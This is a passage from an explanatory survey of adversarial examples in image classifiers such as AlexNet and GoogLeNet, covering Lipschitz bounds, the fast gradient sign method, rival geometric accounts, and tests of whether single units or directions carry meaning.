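By this calculation, a perturbation can't change the class scores by more than about 790,000 times its length. The true limit for these weights may be higher, because Szegedy and colleagues assumed that max pooling never enlarges a difference, which holds only when the pooling windows don't overlap. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, point out that one activation can be the largest in several overlapping windows at once. In AlexNet, it can be the largest in four, so a change of 1 becomes four changes of 1, with a total length of 2. Three such pooling layers multiply the bound by eight, to about 6.3 million. For a differently trained copy of AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated a bound of 36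 million and thought it "probably well above the true Lipschitz constant".

A bound of this size permits adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist. Suppose one layer triples the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has a bound of 3, so the product is 9. But together the layers multiply both numbers by 1.5, so no perturbation grows ninefold. A perturbation grows by the full product only if it arrives at each of the eight layers in the direction that layer stretches most.

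The size of the bound also means little until one compares it with the scores. Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by ten makes the bound ten times as large and changes no label. What counts is the lead of the top score over the runner-up, δ. Avant and Morgansen prove that the label can't change as long as

L‖r‖ < δ/√2

The √2 appears because the shortest route to a tie lowers the top score by δ/2 and raises the runner-up by δ/2. With a lead of 10 points and a bound of 790,000, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.000009, which is smaller than a change of one gray level in a single pixel value. A bound this large doesn't settle whether adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples of any noticeable size, and they suggest penalizing large bounds during training.

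The statistician Cosma Shalizi found this part of the paper "not very persuasive". In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), Shalizi objected that a Lipschitz constant is a global property. It covers every possible input, including static that no camera would produce, and AlexNet's output might change sharply only for inputs like that.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the steepness near actual photographs. They used a copy of AlexNet without normalization layers and examined only its five convolutional layers. The product of the bounds for those layers was 2,510. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they worked out which units were active, reduced the network to the weighted sum it computes near that photograph, and calculated the sum's largest stretch. The highest value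 was 1.44. The product of the bounds is much larger because the directions that successive layers stretch most don't line up, and because the cut-off and the pooling tend to shrink differences.

The same researchers also compared a million random pairs of photographs, and the distance between the outputs was never more than 0.0073 times the distance between the pictures. The stretch of 1.44 in the worst direction near a photograph is therefore large. Per unit of distance, a change in that direction affects the output about 200 times as much as the difference between two unrelated photographs. This comparison answers Shalizi's objection better than the product of the bounds does, because it concerns pictures that AlexNet might really receive.

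Zou and colleagues then moved 50 photographs along their steepest directions until the label changed. With pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, this took a distance on the order of 1,000, or roughly 2.5 gray levels per pixel value, not far from the 1.7 of the ostrich pictures. The steepest direction changed the label more reliably than most of 1,000 random directions. Steepness near a photograph therefore helps predict which perturbations work, but it isn't the whole explanation. The stretch is extreme only for very small steps, and it had fallen far below its starting value by the time the label changed.

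### Steep, but continuous

AlexNet's scores change continuously with the image, so the 2013 paper's abstract is wrong, taken literally, to describe what networks learn as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". The paper's own inequality limits the change in the scores to at most *L* times the length of the perturbation, so the change shrinks toward zero as the perturbation does, however large *L* is. The label does jump where one score overtakes another, but this happens in any classifier with more than one answer. The experiments instead support the view that the scores are steep in a few directions and that photographs lie close to places where the label changes.

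The paper ends by conjecturing how a network can be so accurate when every picture has an adversarial example next to it. These examples may be extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Every stretch of the number line, however short, contains fractions, but fractions take up no length, so a number picked at random is almost certain not to be one. If adversarial examples were like this, ordinary test pictures would almost never include one, even though one would lie arbitrarily close to each of them.

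In a continuous network, adversarial examples can't be dense in the way fractions are. If AlexNet labels a photograph correctly and the top score has any lead at all, the condition proved by Avant and Morgansen gives a distance, perhaps a minute one, within which every picture has the same label. A dense set of adversarial examples would have members inside that distance. Adversarial examples also fill solid regions, unlike fractions, which are single points with other numbers packed between them. Once "ostrich" has a lead in an altered photograph, every picture within some small distance of it is also labeled "ostrich".

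Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, explain that adversarial images would be much less worrying as isolated points that only a guided search can reach than as large, compact regions. A year after the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the comparison with the rational numbers. When they changed an image of a digit steadily in one harmful direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances.

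There may still be an enormous number of regions. Stanislav Fort, in *Multi-attacks* (2023), found single perturbations that changed the labels of more than 100 photographs at once, each to an arbitrarily chosen label. If a perturbation exists for every combination of labels for that many photographs, there must be at least as many perturbations as combinations. From this, Fort estimated that each photograph has something like 10 to the power of 100 separately labeled regions around it. The estimate rests on what Fort calls a simple toy theory, so only its rough scale matters.

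The puzzle behind the conjecture has a simpler solution, because a solid region can be very near a photograph and still be almost impossible to hit by accident. Suppose the boundary with "ostrich" is flat and lies at a certain distance from a photograph with 150,528 pixel values. If the photograph moves ten times that distance in a random direction, the movement is spread over so many dimensions that typically only about 1/388 of it is toward the boundary, and the chance of crossing is less than 1 in 10^300. AlexNet's real boundaries are not flat, and the regions beyond them are more complicated, but the calculation shows that adversarial examples can be close to every photograph and absent from every ordinary test without being dense like the rational numbers.

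## A panda labeled a gibbon: how many tiny changes add up

GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. Goodfellow and colleagues then raised or lowered every number in the picture by 0.007, and GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. To a person, the two pictures look the same. A change of 0.007 is roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, it is lost when the picture is saved as such a file.

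Making the ostrich pictures required a long search for changes that would produce a chosen label. The method for the panda changed the picture in a single step, which pushed it away from "panda" but not toward any particular label. Magnified, the perturbation looks like colored static. GoogLeNet classified the static by itself as "nematode", a kind of worm, with a probability of 8.2%, so even the network did not label the pattern a gibbon.

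Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a single weighted sum. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to the opposite property, extreme nonlinearity.

### Adding up the changes

Take a score that is one weighted sum of *n* inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose no input may move by more than ε. To raise the score as far as possible, add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight, so

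change in s = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

where *m* is the average absolute weight. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total grows in proportion to their number.

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. The score starts at −3, a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, which raises it to 2, a probability of 88%.

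GoogLeNet's input, like AlexNet's, has 150,528 values. If each moves by 1/255, one brightness level, the aligned change is 150,528/255, or about 590 times the average absolute weight. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. What remains is typically √150,528/255, or about 1.5 times the root-mean-square weight (the square root of the average squared weight). When all the weights have an absolute value of 1, the two kinds of change compare as follows:

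| Inputs | Aligned change | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 3 |
| 784 (a digit) | 3.1 | 0.11 | 28 |
| 150,528 (a photograph) | 590 | 1.5 | 388 |

With weights spread along a bell curve, the last ratio falls to about 310.

This is why random noise doesn't fool the network, even when it changes every pixel by as much as the perturbation does. Training on random noise doesn't protect a network either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

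The same arithmetic explains why the difference image covers the whole picture. Every value contributes a little, so the best perturbation under this limit changes all of them by the same amount, up or down, and no region stands out. Each pixel has three color values that can go either way, so the magnified static contains only eight colors. A weight determines the sign of each change, but the result looks like noise if the weights of neighboring pixels have signs in no visible order. The derivation doesn't explain why the signs would lack a visible order.

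### One step, or many

A network's score isn't a single weighted sum, but close to a given picture it behaves like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method uses this approximation:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

*J* is the loss for the correct label *y*, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The whole perturbation requires just one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to alter the panda.

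Projected gradient descent repeats the step, recalculating the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. Suppose ε is 0.03, α is 0.01 and a pixel value starts at 0.50. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, but the projection would return it to 0.53. If the gradient has changed sign after the third step, the fourth lowers the value to 0.52 instead. Repeated steps can therefore follow a curved path, unlike a single step.

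One test of the linear account is how well a single step works. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reduced an ordinary digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% with one step of size 0.3. They also found that for small ε the loss is often so close to linear that one step works nearly as well as many. As ε grows, the successful perturbations align less with the original gradient, and some point partly against it. The linear account therefore works best for changes like the panda's, which are too small to see.

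Goodfellow and colleagues think this near-linearity results from design choices. Engineers prefer units that make training easier, such as those that replace negative sums with zero, and these are exactly linear above the cut-off. The researchers also tested a less linear network, whose units respond only near particular points in image space. When they changed every pixel of each digit by 0.25, this network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. However, the less linear design copes badly with ordinary variation in pictures, and deeper versions were hard to train.

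### Classifiers with no hidden layers

If linearity causes these errors, a classifier that only computes weighted sums should make them too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by a fast gradient sign step of 0.25, the worst possible change of that size for this classifier. A similar classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9% after a step of the same size.

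*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* reports the same weakness in a linear classifier, using photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier had 12.3 million weights and chose the correct label out of 1,000 only 3% of the time. Adding a small fraction of the "goldfish" weights to a picture made the classifier label it "goldfish". Fooling such an inaccurate classifier is less impressive than fooling GoogLeNet, but it shows that adversarial examples don't require depth.

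The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If several networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, a perturbation aligned with one network should roughly align with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to other classifiers. When a linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the network with localized units was 54.3%.

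*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) complicates this by reporting that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are perpendicular, although their boundaries between labels align well. Exactly perpendicular gradients would seem to rule out shared weights, but gradients at an angle of 87 degrees also look perpendicular. In 150,528 dimensions, a step along one such gradient still raises the other network's score about 20 times as much as a random step of the same length. Such a slight resemblance might be enough for some transfer, though it is much weaker than the linear account suggests.

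### A boundary tilted toward the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the derivation overlooks how more inputs increase the ordinary score as well as the perturbation's contribution, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers mislabeled 99% of the digits when the average change was about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger pictures had 51 times as many pixels.

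They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and a right half that is all black or all white. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. Changing its answer requires turning the right half gray and then toward the other color, which anyone can see. Moving every pixel by 1/255 covers less than 1% of the distance to the decision boundary.

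Both results are convincing evidence that linearity and many inputs are not sufficient. They don't change the fact that an aligned change's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The derivation lacks a reason why a classifier's lead should be small compared with ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

Tanay and Griffin answer that the boundary between labels can tilt until it lies almost flat against the data. Suppose pictures of two classes sit at −1 and +1 along one direction, *u*, and all sit at 0 along another, *v*. The sign of the score u + kv then labels every picture correctly whatever the value of *k*. But each picture's distance from the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which falls from 1 when *k* is 0 to about 0.01 when *k* is 100. The shortest way across the boundary is then almost entirely along *v*, the direction in which real pictures never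 differ. The labels stay nearly as accurate if pictures vary slightly along *v*. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance along *v* is a millionth of that along *u*, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but reduces a typical picture's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

They suspect that overfitting causes the tilt. In a version of the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise, so a classifier could get every picture right only by memorizing the noise. A classifier with a penalty on large weights stayed almost upright. Without the penalty, it fitted every training picture by tilting nearly all the way, and its adversarial perturbations became faint, fine-grained and meaningless to look at, like those for GoogLeNet. This result also weakens another of their objections, that linear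 classifiers have only visible, readable perturbations. The weights of linear classifiers trained on digits did resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, but the type of perturbation evidently depends on the training.

Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for networks that do well on new pictures. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, the classifier with smooth weights was harder to fool but only 1.6% accurate, while one with much noisier weights was 2.8% accurate and could be fooled by virtually invisible changes. Similarly, when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the pixels of their digits before training, the boundary tilted strongly and accuracy on new digits improved slightly. If tilting helps with new pictures, it can't be merely a way of memorizing the training set.

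### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

In another rival account, the cause is high-dimensional geometry rather than linearity or training. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaces pictures with random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trains a network to classify which sphere a point is on. After 50 million training examples, the network made no errors on 20 million new points. A guided search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

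Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. A cap around the pole that contains just 1% of the surface therefore reaches nearly down to the equator, close to almost everything else. The mathematicians Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman had proved in 1977 that, of all regions with a given share of the surface, a cap is on average the farthest from a random point. Gilmer and colleagues applied this to classifiers: if the errors form a cap, no other classifier with the same error rate can keep them farther away. For an error rate of μ, the greatest possible average distance is approximately

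Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

This limit applies to every classifier that makes some errors, linear or not, but only on spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to build a nearly perfect classifier for the same problem that also resists perturbations, so robustness is possible even there. The limit seems to be much looser for real pictures. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of handwritten digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The errors could have been about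 five times as far away, so something about the network must have brought them closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that this kind of geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### A sheet with shallow dimples

The dimpled manifold model combines parts of these accounts. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and researchers often imagine that part as a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, had pointed out that a great many directions lead off such a sheet, and that training never tests the network in them. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first pulls the boundary between two labels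 close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it to put each training picture on the correct side. This is easier if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because the dimples can then stay shallow. In this model, a small change straight off the sheet is enough to make the network label a cat "guacamole", even though real pictures of guacamole are far away along the sheet.

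On this view, the perturbation looks like static because it moves the image perpendicular to the sheet, and a typical perpendicular direction changes every pixel slightly. It isn't green and mushy because it doesn't move the image toward pictures of guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues tested the idea by splitting perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the label alone. The part along the sheet was much smaller and barely affected the scores, but it made visual sense when magnified. In a perturbation meant to make the network read an 8 as a 2, this part darkened strokes to open the 8's two loops. A difference image may therefore contain a readable component hidden by a larger, unreadable one that causes most of the change in the scores.

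The weak point is how they located the sheet. They used an autoencoder that compresses pictures heavily, which discards fine detail. Whatever it can't reproduce counts as "off the sheet", so that part would tend to look like fine-grained noise whether or not the model is right about the boundary. Gilmer and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the sphere, so adversarial examples don't have to lie off the data. Shamir and colleagues themselves leave transfer unexplained.

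### Where the weights come from

The linear account takes the weights as given and explains why a perturbation aligned with them is so much more effective than noise, and why it can be spread too thinly for anyone to see. It doesn't explain why training produced weights, or gradients, that point in these directions. For the panda, the fast gradient sign method gives the sign of all 150,528 changes, but it doesn't explain why making one particular red value slightly brighter should count against "panda". Two proposals, tilting and dimples, treat the directions as by-products of fitting the training pictures. The directions could instead be useful patterns in the data that people don't notice, and researchers tested this possibility by training new networks on the perturbations.

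## AlexNet's internal units: whether single units carry the meaning

Szegedy and colleagues also argued in their 2013 paper that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. This matters for finding out which features changed when AlexNet relabeled a bus as an ostrich, because single units are the obvious place to look. Le and colleagues had already found one in QuocNet that responded to faces.

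### Random combinations of units

Researchers usually gave a unit a meaning by finding the pictures that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. In symbols, they looked for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

over a set of pictures kept out of training. As before, φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for picture *x*, and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum that gives a picture's value along a direction, which here is just the activation of unit *i*. "Arg max" means the picture with the highest result. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced eᵢ with a random direction *v*:

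x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

Suppose a layer of three units has activations 3, 0 and 1 for a sheepdog and 1, 0 and 4 for a poodle. The sheepdog activates the first unit more strongly, by 3 to 1. But along the direction with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0.7, the poodle scores higher, by 3.3 to 2.2.

Szegedy and colleagues looked at which images most strongly activated single units and which most strongly activated random directions, which are random mixtures of units. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits, then for AlexNet with ImageNet's validation photographs. In the digit network, one unit responded most to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded most to a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's top photographs also seemed to belong together, both for single units and for random directions. If single units carried the meaning, one might expect a random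 mixture of them to respond to unrelated pictures. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning. They compared this to the lists of numbers that some language programs use to represent words, where directions correspond to relations between words but the individual numbers probably mean nothing.

The pictures could look coherent for another reason. If *v* has length 1, then for any two pictures *x* and *y*

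|⟨φ(x), v⟩ − ⟨φ(y), v⟩| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

so pictures that are close together in activation space have similar values in every direction. If AlexNet gives all fluffy white dogs similar activations and one of them comes first in some random direction, the others will be close behind, and the top of the list will fill up with white dogs. This would happen in any layer that groups similar pictures together, whether or not its units have a special role. There is also a reason to expect that they do, because the cut-off at zero acts on each unit separately and not on mixtures of units. The 2013 paper judges the rows of pictures by eye, without a count of coherent rows or a blind comparison.

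### Scoring units against labeled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgment with a score. They assembled pictures labeled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colors. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

A convolutional unit has an activation at every position in a picture. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of the positions in the whole collection. They marked the regions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the picture, and compared them with the labeled regions for each concept:

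overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

A unit's score for a concept is the number of pixels that both the unit and the concept's label mark, divided by the number that either marks. Both counts are totals over many pictures. If a unit marks 6,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 10,000, and 2,000 are in both regions, the score is 2,000/14,000, or about 0.14. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. A layer's rating is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog units count once.

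The 0.04 threshold is lenient. If the region a unit marks and the region the concept covers are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap. But a much stricter threshold would exclude good detectors of common concepts. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scenes instead of on ImageNet. Raters could agree on a meaning for 194 of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, where units respond to simpler patterns, the figures were 37% and 82%.

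To test the claim about random directions, they rotated the activation space of the fifth layer. A rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 new directions, each a mixture of the old units, and leaves all distances unchanged. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for snow, and another has the reverse. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first new direction has the value 0.71 for both dogs and snow, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second has 0.71 for one and −0.71 for the other. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the rotated network gives every picture the same label as the original.

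The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as before, though perhaps different ones.

The same team's longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and one trained on scenes. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The scene network lost more, but it had more to begin with. When the team retrained the upper layers of a scene network, accuracy was 51.9% using the original activations and 51.7% using the rotated ones.

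### How both findings can hold

The retraining result supports Szegedy and colleagues' claim that the information is in the layer's activation space, since the rotated layer was just as useful for labeling pictures even though most of its detectors were gone. But they were wrong that units are no different from random directions. Their test, looking at rows of top pictures, was too weak to reveal the difference.

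Each row contains only a few of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The overlap score uses 0.5% of the positions in more than 60,000 pictures, an area equal to about 300 whole pictures. It falls when a unit marks the wrong places or misses the right ones. The two tests can give conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues show that, after the rotation, the top pictures for the best "head" direction looked highly consistent, but its overlap score was lower than that of the best single unit.

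A unit also gets no credit for a concept missing from the collection, such as the corner of a room, and the method can't identify a group of units that represents a concept jointly.

The rotation experiment also tested only random directions, whereas a researcher can choose a direction deliberately. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a weighted combination of AlexNet's units for each concept and compared it with the best single unit. In the fifth layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at marking where the concept was, and for 88.1% at recognizing whether it was present. A combination has many more adjustable weights, but this alone can't explain the result, because Fong and Vedaldi scored both on pictures they hadn't used for training. Most of the exceptions involved very small objects or concepts with few training pictures.

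The number of units needed depended on the concept. Fifteen units recognized scenes nearly as well as a larger number did, while most other kinds of concepts needed up to 50. Some units also helped recognize several concepts, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

AlexNet's individual units represent concepts much better than random directions do, but usually worse than well-chosen directions. However, a direction found by training on labels shows only what can be read from the layer. The later layers may not use that direction at all.

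### Adversarial images as a test of a unit's name

If a unit is named for the photographs that activate it most strongly, the name should also fit other images that activate it strongly. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested this with adversarial images. They made ten altered versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each aimed at one of the ten labels to which the networks assigned the lowest probabilities. They optimized each perturbation against AlexNet and two later networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, at the same time. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of real photographs that activated it most strongly with the corresponding 1% of adversarial images.

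In pool5, AlexNet's last pooling layer, the real photographs that activated a unit most strongly often shared an object or part of one. The adversarial images that activated it most strongly generally had no visible content in common, and AlexNet mislabeled many of them as the object the unit had seemed to detect. The same happened in the other two networks. One VGG-16 unit appeared to detect bird heads. The adversarial images that activated it most strongly showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network mislabeled as birds, while adversarial images of real birds did not activate it strongly.

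Dong and colleagues identified the real photographs and the adversarial images that most strongly activated each unit. They compared the classes of the photographs with what the adversarial images actually showed and with the wrong labels those images were designed to produce. For units that appeared to detect more specific concepts, the photographs' classes matched the true content of the adversarial images less and the wrong labels more.

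The layer's activations as a whole moved in the same direction. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, an adversarial image was on average 1.07 times as far from photographs of its true class as those photographs were from one another. Its distance from photographs of the wrong class was only 0.80 times the usual distance between the two classes.

Dong and colleagues concluded that these units don't detect objects, but respond to "recurrent discriminative patches", meaning patterns that usually accompany a certain label. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment's design partly guarantees the result. AlexNet computes its labels from the pool5 activations, so a perturbation can produce the label "bird" only by changing those activations into ones that the later layers classify as a bird. The units that usually respond to birds are very likely among those that change. Still, the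 result shows that the name "bird head detector" is inaccurate, because a unit that fit the name would have a low activation whenever a picture contained no bird. After the researchers retrained the networks on adversarial images, the two sets of images that most activated each unit became much more alike, so how well such names fit depends partly on how a network is trained.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues found similar behavior but drew a more favorable conclusion about unit names. They altered a photograph so that a VGG-16 trained on scenes changed its label from "ski resort" to "bedroom". Units they had named for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images,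 the units that changed most were those most important to the old and new labels.

The researchers identified the important units by setting units to zero. When they removed the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all 365 kinds of scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The units' names therefore give a readable and fairly well-supported account of which features changed. The network lost its evidence for snow and gained false evidence for a bed. But the names don't explain why this particular speckle activates a bed unit.

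The disagreement is partly about what "detect" means. A smoke alarm that steam can set off is still a smoke alarm, but "it goes off when there is smoke" doesn't fully describe it. The images that activate a unit most can show that its highest activations in a certain collection come from pictures of birds. They don't show that birds are the cause, or that nothing else could produce the same activation.

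*LINE* (2026) tests the first of these by using an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph while preserving the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced one ResNet-50 unit's activation almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. This is good evidence that the volcano and the train caused the activations in those photographs, but a perturbation might still activate the same units in an image that contains neither object.

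### Activations below the extreme

Favorite images describe a unit at its most active, and this accounts for little of what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the unit:

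| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs matter about 7.6 times as much as average ones, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. The other photographs may also show something different. One unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector and think its response to dogs was a mistake. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues lowered the activation threshold for two AlexNet units that had matched horses and paintings, respectively, the best match for both became the color brown.

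A small perturbation can change AlexNet's output through these lower activations, because tiny changes add up across units as they do across pixels. AlexNet's "ostrich" score is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations. Suppose 2,000 of these each change by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, and their weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. The score then rises by 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 2 points, which makes "ostrich" about 7.4 times as likely relative to a label whose score stays the same. None of the 2,000 units needs to come near its maximum, so the images that activate each unit most strongly would not help explain the change.

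*Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) reports a similar pattern in one layer of a network. The changes between an image and its adversarial copy were in units in the middle of the activation range, while the highest outputs stayed the same.

In the ski resort experiment, a few important units changed most, which suggests that the changes aren't always spread so evenly. A perturbation may well change a few units a lot and many others slightly. Restoring the original activations of only the few important units could show how much each group contributes to the wrong label, which can't be determined from the size of the changes.

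### Units or directions in newer networks

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a layer represents more features than it has units. Many researchers therefore now inspect directions in a layer's activation space instead of units. To find these directions, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list.

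*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares single units with directions in a small pilot test. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated sets of four synthesized images, some for randomly chosen units and some for directions from a sparse autoencoder, from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The directions scored substantially higher, which favors them, but the test still relies on whether a few pictures seem to belong together, as it did in 2013.

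Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give reasons to distrust that impression. They had people study images that strongly activated a direction, then click where it would be active in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, people's clicks scored 86 for a network trained on labeled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six networks tested. Yet people were most confident about DINOv2's directions when describing them in words.

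Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test of single units. In that test, people see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, because they could rule out the wrong image without understanding what the unit responded to. An earlier study's score of 83% for ResNet-50 therefore overstates how well people understood its units.

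Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence remains inconclusive on whether directions from sparse autoencoders are easier to understand than units. They adapted a stricter test from research on language models. A language model proposes a concept for a direction from captions of small image patches, and a language model then uses only that concept to predict how active the direction will be in patches from other images. The test includes randomly chosen images as well as those that activate the direction most, so a concept that fits only the strongly activating images can score lower. The results did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with one another, so a direction that looks easy to interpret on one measure may look obscure on another.

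## Heat maps and synthesized pictures tested where the answer is known

Measures of interpretability can disagree, so researchers have also tested tools in cases where they already knew something about the right answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, for example, so a picture that explains how a trained network recognizes a bird should look different for a random network. And if an experimenter has secretly trained a network to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada", a good tool should reveal the fork.

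Most of these tests concern two kinds of tools. A heat map scores each pixel of a photograph by its supposed importance to the network's answer. A feature visualization is a synthesized image that strongly activates a chosen unit, like the face that Le and colleagues made for QuocNet.

### Scoring pixels with the gradient

The simplest heat map uses brightness to show the size of each entry in the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "ostrich". The fast gradient sign method, which produces adversarial perturbations, starts with nearly the same calculation.

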